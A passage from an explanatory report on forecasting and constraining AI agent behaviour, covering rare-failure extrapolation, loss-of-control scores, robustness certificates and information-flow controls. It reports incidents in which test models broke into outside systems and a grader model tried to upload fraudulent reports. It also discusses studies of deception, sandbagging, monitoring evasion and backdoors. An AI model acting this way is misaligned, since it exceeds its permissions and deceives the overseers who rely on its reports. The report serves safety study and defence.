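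| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | Six to eight months until Anthropic found it |

Human reading speed can't explain delays this long. Nobody was watching many of these runs as they happened. There were sometimes warnings. In the wallet case, and in another where a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether its actions were ethical. Someone reading it at the time might have stopped the run.

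Finding such cases afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then discovered the January case and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. People would have needed 920,000 hours to review them at six minutes per transcript. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

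When one model checks another, the result depends on the checker. Forlini also reports that on 6 October, an OpenAI model serving as the company's automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation. In the hospital case, the grader had marked some responses correct and others incorrect.

A company can also detect a problem and keep quiet about it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees to stay silent, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

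The causes partly match the three factors that make AI systems hard to predict. Small details had large effects in Anthropic's tests, where a misconfigured environment connected the models to the open internet and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also traced part of the problem to training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, which then attacked outside systems in simulations. None of Anthropic's released models that it tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause, and at the end of August it was still investigating whether the models in the real incidents had worked out that their targets were real.

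Ordinary testing probably would not have predicted most of these incidents. Even if all 19 of OpenAI's cases had come from only one billion runs, the rate would be about one in 53 million, and testers would need about 158 million runs without an incident to show the true rate was lower. The comparison is rough because the search may have missed cases and the runs involved many different tasks.

Both companies therefore changed the conditions in which their models run. OpenAI blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. It also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out rules for investigating and reporting such cases. Anthropic introduced a monitor that can block an attempted escape from a test environment, end the task and alert a person. After the later incidents,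 including the false tip, it also began changing how it trains its models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its cases, some of which involved government websites, as having minimal real-world impact. By contrast, Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how late the company had disclosed it. Minor damage in these cases doesn't show that anyone was in control, because nobody had deliberately limited it.

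### When predictability isn't enough, or isn't wanted

Predicting a harm doesn't prevent it unless someone acts on the prediction. According to the OECD's record, OpenAI had warned of potential risks before developers reported the deleted databases. A retailer might profit from a predictable fault. If its agent refuses 3% of valid claims and few of those customers complain, the manager could know the exact figure and still leave the agent as it is.

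In some work, such as brainstorming, people don't want to predict everything a system will do. A chess engine would teach its owner nothing if the owner could foresee every move. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a related trade-off in organisations. Rules that keep employees aligned with a company's goals also limit the range of problems those employees can handle. A company that restricts its experts too tightly can therefore lose control of the result it wanted from them.

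Unpredictability also helps against an adversary. Suppose a fraudster gains $40 from each forged receipt that succeeds and loses $500 if the retailer catches it. If the agent checks every tenth receipt and the fraudster knows this, he can submit his forgeries in between. If it checks a random 10%, he can't predict which receipts it will check, and his expected result per forgery is 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $500, a loss of $14. The manager can still predict the system's overall behaviour, as she needs to, because she knows how many receipts the agent will check and what it will do when it finds a forgery.

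These objections show that a safe system doesn't have to be predictable in every detail. But feedback comes too late if a harm can't be undone, or if it would be complete before anyone could detect and stop it. For such harms, someone must be able to predict, before the system runs, that it won't cause the harm or that something outside it will prevent the harm. For the refund agent, this requirement covers emptying the retailer's account and deleting its order records, but not the wording of a reply or a $20 mistake that the retailer can correct next week.

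Developers can predict what a barrier will block even when they can't predict what an agent will do. OpenAI couldn't realistically have foreseen that a question about medical spending would lead to a break-in at that portal, but an agent with no route to the internet couldn't have reached it. An engineer can inspect a network connection far more easily than billions of weights. She still has to check the connection itself and not rely on a description of it, because the instructions in Anthropic's tests also described an environment with no internet access.

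## Forecasting behaviour before deployment

No barrier stops every mistake, so before the manager switches on the refund agent, she also wants to forecast how it will behave. She can make the forecast herself, ask the agent for it, or get it from a separate model. The agent's own confidence can miss whole groups of failures, and the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than an outside model, so she is left with people and separate models.

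### How well people anticipate errors

Language models often handle hard tasks but fail at easier ones. People who can do hard things can usually do easier ones, so someone who has watched an agent work out partial refunds in three currencies will probably assume that it can also read a date. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model answer one question changed their expectations about another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged what the more capable models could do.

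In *Nature* the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported that models made more errors on questions people considered harder, but that no level of difficulty was low enough to be safe. Newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible. On difficult questions, people checking the answers often missed the errors.

People also misjudge how well they can predict a system. *Perceived System Predictability* measures how predictable a system feels to its users. They rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," and the score is the average. After checking the scale with 200 participants, the researchers had another 200 predict the outputs of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. They varied how random the program was and whether it explained its outputs.

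People who felt more able to predict the program did tend to predict it better. But explanations changed how able they felt without changing how often they were right. Added randomness made their predictions worse but did not make them feel less able to predict the program. People who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well. A supplier could therefore add explanations to the refund agent and change how predictable it seems to the manager without helping her predict it. She would learn more by having her clerks write down what they expect the agent to do with each of 200 messages, then comparing their forecasts with what it does.

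People can predict how an opaque system will behave, but their predictions fail when its behaviour is non-linear. They also cannot foresee the effect of poisoned data if none of the cases they have watched contained the trigger.

### Training a model to predict another

A validity predictor is a second model that estimates, from a description of a task, the probability that the AI system will succeed at it. To train one, a developer gives the system thousands of tasks and records which it gets right. The predictor can learn from far more cases than a clerk can watch. The manager could train one on the 2,000 cases her clerk has already checked. The forecast would be ready before the agent pays anyone, whereas Rabanser and colleagues collected their confidence scores after each task.

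How well a predictor handles new kinds of task depends heavily on how it describes them. A predictor that uses only the words of a task might learn that the system often fails on messages containing "voucher", which won't help when the retailer starts selling gift subscriptions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes tasks by what they demand of whoever attempts them.

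They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options. In one classic puzzle, someone moves a marble while a girl is away, and the solver must say where she will look for it. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

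GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and built a profile of each model's abilities. For each scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average accuracy on those questions was 62%. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times in the test would lower that average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

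A profile is enough for rough forecasts. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (which averages the results of many decision trees) on the 19 numbers and each model's past results. They compared it with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model fine-tuned to read the question and predict success.

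The table gives their discrimination scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Questions being forecast | Demand ratings | Summaries of words | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The predictor trained on demand ratings showed no better discrimination than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but its discrimination fell less on new ones. It was also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, its forecasts differed from actual success rates by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings existed, training the predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

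Even so, 0.75 is a modest score for deciding which cases to check. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of requests, and the forecasts for its successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. If the manager has her staff check the 10% of cases with the lowest forecasts, they will catch about 45% of the failures at a score of 0.84 and about 32% at 0.75. Checking a random 10% of cases would catch 10% of the failures, so the predictor is useful, but most failures would still be missed.

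The forecasts were also less accurate for models that reason at length before answering. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the stronger models fail, and that its benchmarks left gaps in the range of demands. If they are right, a broader collection would help. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the ratings for another purpose, choosing small sets of test questions that can stand in for large ones.

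These predictors work on opaque systems because they use only questions and results. They are less reliable when small changes in input sharply alter a system's behaviour. Two messages with the same ratings get the same forecast, even if a comma makes the agent pay one refund and refuse the other. The predictors also largely fail to detect altered data. The scale for unusual tasks makes some allowance for questions a model may have seen in training, but an odd phrase that triggers a backdoor doesn't make a refund request more demanding, so the predictor would forecast success even though the agent would pay the attacker.

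### Replaying past conversations

A developer can also forecast how often a new model will misbehave by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another. The company then counts the undesirable replies and, after release, checks its forecast against real use. The requests come from ordinary use, so they give the new model few signs that it is being tested.

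The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that they predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

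Outsiders can't normally access a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that users of older OpenAI models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with the rates in real use.

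The forecasts were off by a factor of three to four on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 100 conversations from one that happens once in 100,000. GPT-5.1 had also learned to use web search as a calculator, and the replay reproduced this quirk at a rate similar to the real one.

Six of the 19 kinds of failure, such as misreporting whether work is finished, relate more to agents. The errors for these six were about 37 times larger. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and Sheahan and Carroll think it lacks the situations in which such failures occur.

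A similar difficulty would arise with the refund agent. When the supplier offers a new model, the manager could replay last month's 10,000 messages and compare its decisions with the old model's. But if the new model asks for a receipt where the old one issued a refund, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits, and someone has to simulate the rest of the conversation.

Replaying real past messages works even when the model is opaque, and it doesn't rely on similar messages having similar outcomes. However, it assumes that future messages will resemble past ones, so it can miss the effects of drift and of triggers that nobody has used yet. Like other random testing, it can also miss the rarest harms, which need a different method.

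### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Suppose the manager tests 1,000 messages and the agent makes no improper payments. Each message still has some probability of causing one, because the agent's replies vary at random. If she could measure those probabilities, she could use the highest ones to estimate how likely the worst message she receives in a year is to cause an improper payment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

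A message's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Q(n) is the value of p that only one message in n exceeds, so it is roughly the highest p to expect among n messages. The manager can use a test of 1,000 messages to estimate Q(100) and, less precisely, Q(1,000), but wants Q(100,000).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century, makes such a forecast possible. It shows that the largest values of many different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the shape here is the one called Gumbel, after converting each probability into a score:

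ψ = −log(−log p)

For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of messages scoring above ψ is a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

By definition, the share above the one-in-n score is 1/n. Substituting this into the equation and solving for the score gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

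In practice, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same ratio each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst message in a hundred has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a wrong payment, and the worst in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ probability. −log Q(n) has then fallen from 6 to 4, a ratio of two thirds. Applying that ratio again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the worst message in 10,000. The forecast is about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and about 6.5% for the worst in a million.

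To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making that substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the questions to forecast results for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The alternative method they tested for comparison assumes that all the scores, not just the highest, follow a bell curve. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

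| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a set probability, from 1,000 test questions | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the average. The extreme-value method also underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because that takes little computation, although many other answers would be just as harmful.

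They also forecast whether any of a large set of company instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had yet made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

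The method assumes that test messages and deployment messages come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. If a fraudster finds a wording that works on the refund agent and posts it on a forum, a type of message that was one in a million can become one in a hundred overnight. A backdoor would break the forecast more completely, because none of the ten highest scores would come from a message containing the trigger. The forecasts also depend on which messages happen to be in the test, and the researchers never checked forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test.

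### Measuring very small probabilities

The extrapolation needs accurate values of p, which take many samples to estimate when p is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

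They used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. Among 500 samples, about 100 are harmful and each counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

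Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, further reduced the sampling needed for one small Qwen model. They blended the model with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated the trend to the original model. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line as the blends approached the original, but they have no theory that guarantees this for other models.

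Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, not meant to trick the model, could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each question 25 times. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. An estimate for one message is therefore a poor guide to the risk from its paraphrases. The risk was more regular across many messages, and estimates from 30% of the rewritten questions accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%.

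Such forecasts cope with non-linear behaviour by estimating how common and how large the jumps are, without predicting where they occur. They can do this only if the sample includes enough jumps. For the same reason, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern Jones and colleagues found may depend more on how the questions in a dataset vary than on the model. If so, a retailer with a different mix of customers would need a new forecast, even for the same agent.

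Both ways of reducing the number of samples require access to the model's internals or token probabilities, plus an unsafe version of the model, and the retailer has neither. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's replies. They measured how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers, which cost money to produce, and tested most of the models for endless repetition too.

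Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Their method might keep the tenth of prompts with the longest replies, generate more prompts like those, and again keep the top tenth. If a fifth of the replies to the next set exceed the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. As few as 200 replies can be enough for an estimate. However, a program generates the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, which may not resemble anything a customer would write. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

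### A score for loss of control

A developer can't measure how often a model escapes human control by waiting for it to happen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to forecast it from simpler tests. Their score combines three factors:

- Misaligned motive, which covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI and flattery.
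- Harm-enabling capability, which covers acting autonomously, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion, which covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

They measured these 13 aspects with 29 sets of tests, averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each factor, and multiplied the three scores. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.096. Multiplying reflects the idea that losing control requires all three factors, so a model with no ability to evade monitoring would score 0 whatever its motives. The factor scores are averages of test results, so their product isn't a probability.

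To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers ran 13 models through simulations in four risk domains: modifying themselves without permission, undermining competing AI agents, pursuing a hidden goal, and working with other agents to get round restrictions. Each domain has five scenarios with 20 cases each. A case counted as a failure if the model completed the harmful task and a monitor, GPT-4.1, missed it. Each domain provides 65 data points, one for each model in each scenario, that pair the model's score on the relevant aspects with its failure rate.

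| Comparison | Points | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and average failure rate | 13 | 0.84 |
| Unauthorised self-modification | 65 | 0.51 |
| Undermining competitors | 65 | 0.55 |
| Hidden goals | 65 | 0.62 |
| Working with other agents | 65 | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.84 means that the score accounts for about 70% of the variation in average failure rates between the models. For particular scenarios, the share is only 26% to 41%. The score is therefore better at identifying which models are riskier overall than at predicting what a model will do in a given situation. The 0.84 correlation also rests on only 13 models. Even if they were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95, and the evidence is weaker than that because five of them belong to the same Qwen family. The 65 points in each domain aren't independent either, since every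 model contributes five.

A correlation across models can't show how likely any of them is to escape control. If every model's failure rate in real use were a hundredth of its rate in the simulations, the correlation would be the same. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which the researchers call below a substantial level. But nobody knows whether 0.17 is close to a dangerous level, because no loss of control has been observed that could be used to calibrate the scores.

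The correlation also doesn't show that the three factors cause the failures. Some scenarios encourage the harmful behaviour. In one published example, the model has instructions to hide a copy of malicious code before deleting the original. A model that readily follows bad instructions might do badly on both the tests and the simulations for that reason alone. An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B provides some causal evidence. When the researchers fine-tuned the model against its worst motives, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. But they measured the improvement on the same 400 cases, so it may not carry over to other situations.

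The score needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on opaque models. It works less well for non-linear behaviour, because the 20 cases in each scenario vary only in surface details, and a model might behave differently in a situation unlike any of the 20 scenarios. The largest gap is that the data may not represent real use. The models scored an average of 0.71 for awareness of their situation, which includes recognising that someone is monitoring them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get a low score and a low failure rate in the simulations, and so fit the correlation.

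## Engineering measures that make behaviour more predictable

Besides forecasting the agent's behaviour, the manager and her supplier can change the agent or its setting so that there is less to forecast. Making the server's arithmetic deterministic is one such change, but it leaves the agent just as sensitive to small changes in its input, such as an added comma.

### Proofs that a small change won't matter

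A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The most widely applicable way to obtain one is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of an input, such as a photo, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A slight change to the photo can flip the answer for a single copy, but it hardly alters the collection of noisy copies as a whole, so it has little effect on how often each answer occurs.

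Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote can't change within this radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value in the photo.
- p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

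Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cracked" for 90% of the noisy copies of a kettle photo and "undamaged" for the rest. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker can't reverse the vote with a change smaller than 0.64, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Even for the classifier that a given change would hurt most, which is the case used in the proof, a change of 0.3 lowers the share of "cracked" answers only from 90% to 75%.

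The formula requires no assumptions about the network, so it works on opaque ones of any size. Its main drawback is computing time, because the system has to estimate p_A from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the radius rises only to 1.90. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times faster.

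These radii are small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps, the full range, in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. The attack that fooled the simple crack detector moved 150,528 values by one step each, which is a change of 1.52 on the same scale. The 4/255 shifts used to test adversarially trained models amount to a change of 6.1.

Engineers can also design the network to have a known Lipschitz constant. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with up to two billion weights from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The layers' bounds then multiply to 1 instead of 10²⁶⁴, and a single run gives a certificate that doesn't depend on sampling. The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photos that the model classifies correctly and with a guarantee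 at the given radius.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Known Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Known Lipschitz constant (Hu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

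Guarantees are now possible for networks with billions of weights, but they come with a large loss of accuracy compared with the best ordinary classifiers, which label about 91% of unaltered photos correctly.

A third approach uses software that tries to prove that a trained network has a given property for every input in a given range. It has been applied to networks much smaller than language models, which have billions of weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks that entrants had to analyse. The largest had 138 million weights, but the transformers for classifying images had at most 76,000, because the team that proposed them had deliberately shrunk them.

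### Guarantees for text

Words can't be altered by adding a little numerical noise, so researchers delete them at random instead. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) classifies many copies of a text, each with random tokens deleted, and takes a vote among the results. The outcome is guaranteed not to change if up to a certain number of tokens are inserted, deleted or replaced. The method was tested on tasks such as spam detection with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, using 4,000 copies for each guarantee. Deleting a larger share of the tokens in longer texts raised the average number of changes covered by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

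Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a rough substitute for comparing meanings. A customer can paraphrase a whole message without changing its meaning, but a certificate with a small radius won't cover the paraphrase. A customer can also reverse the meaning of "the parcel arrived" with one edit, by adding "not". If a certificate covers that edit, the agent has to make the same decision about both messages, and one of the decisions will probably be wrong. For refunds, the manager wants the agent to ignore some small changes and respond to others, and a count of edits can't distinguish between them.

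A claim to have certified a larger model is unsound. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports guarantees for a Llama model with eight billion weights against more than 14 changed tokens on average, when each copy keeps 70% of the tokens. But a single changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, and if the model reacts to it, that token decides the vote. The paper's proof leads to a stricter condition than its theorem states. To guarantee a decision against any five changes, more than half of the copies must contain none of the changed tokens, so each copy can keep only about an eighth of the message.

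Certificates for models that read both pictures and text are sounder but cover only the picture. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to copies of an image, had a second model judge each reply harmful or harmless, and certified the majority verdict. On four large graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. With 100 copies, the certificate covered image changes about half as large as with 10,000.

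A certificate also shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A program that labelled every kettle as cracked would get a certificate of unlimited radius, because no change to the photo would alter its answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier can get a certificate for a wrong decision, or for a photo that an attacker has already altered. They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn which attacks would fail.

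### Records, signatures and filters

Certificates do not protect against poisoned training data, so the supplier needs other measures, such as provenance records and signed datasets. A provenance record lists where each document came from, who collected it and what anyone has done to it since. To sign a dataset, the publisher computes a hash of every file and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hashes to check whether a file has changed since signing, because altering even one character changes the file's hash.

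Checking training files against signed hashes exposes any changes made after signing. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can replace the picture later. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of two such datasets for $60. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. The hashes take little storage, but websites also resize and recompress their pictures, so a strict check discards many harmless files. Signed hashes also can't reveal problems that were already in the data when it was signed, such as a clerk's mistakes.

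Filtering removes unwanted documents before training. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filter added less than 1% to the computation required and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. The filter worked because the developers knew which topic to look for, so it would be much less useful against a poisoned document whose topic nobody has guessed.

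### Limits on what untrusted text can trigger

The retailer can't filter its customers' messages in this way, because the agent's job is to read them, but it can control what the messages can cause the agent to do. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each tool call.

*Flowsh* (2026), which applies this method to an agent's command line, describes two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the finance and support teams may read a payment record, and the support and warehouse teams may read a complaint, then only the support team may read a summary of both. The software blocks data from being sent to anyone not on its list. The check runs outside the model,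 so it still applies if the model has a backdoor or follows a hidden instruction.

A strict version would block every payment by the refund agent, because every case begins with an untrusted message and everything the agent did afterwards would also be untrusted. *APPA* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, and lets the agent inspect untrusted text in a separate context that does not contaminate the main one. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, and none of the 1,320 attack attempts against the protected system succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as 0.23%, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

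The retailer also needs rules about when an untrusted message may influence a payment. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this endorsement. The manager might let the customer's message supply the order number, if it matches an order from the same account, but take the amount and bank details from the retailer's records. A fraudster could still obtain a refund for an undamaged kettle, but couldn't redirect the money or raise the sum. The labels limit what a claim can affect, but someone still has to check whether the kettle is cracked.

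The software that carries out the checks has its own weaknesses. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, has one model write a plan from the trusted request alone, then checks the origin of each value as the plan runs. The plans are written in a form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that its flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language. The checks also make systems less useful. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that systems of several agents lose less usefulness when they balance direct communication with isolation, but that rearranging the agents can recover only part of the loss.

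### Models that people can read

If opacity is the problem, the retailer can use a model that its staff can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate on data from Florida.

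This is partly because noisy data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and when there are many, some are likely to be simple. However, neither model in the example was very accurate, so it shows only that extra complexity did not improve accuracy on that task.

Readable models can also expose errors in the data. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers it. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors could see the rule in the readable model and remove it. An opaque network trained on the same records could have learned the same rule without anyone noticing. The readable model was about as accurate as the opaque methods the researchers compared it with.

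No model simple enough for people to inspect comes close to a large neural network at understanding messages or photos, so a manager who uses an AI agent to handle returns can't replace the whole agent with one. She can divide the task instead. A language model reads the customer's message and fills in a form with the order number, the date and the reason for the return. A short program then applies the thirty-day limit and calculates the refund, and an engineer can check that program line by line. The language model can still misread a date, but an employee can compare the form with the message more easily than she can judge a refund decision made by the model.

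People who can see how a model works may still fail to anticipate its mistakes. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see how a simple model priced apartments were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### A restricted domain and the right to refuse

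Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself. The manager can do the same by limiting the agent to domestic orders under $100, in English, for products it was tested on. This helps with all three factors because it removes many of the untested cases and the unusual messages where a jump or a trigger is more likely to be hidden. The drawback is that her staff must handle the work outside these limits.

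A domain is useful only if software can check whether a case falls inside it. The order record shows the currency, but not whether a customer's story is unusual. For such cases, the agent needs a way to detect its own uncertainty and refuse.

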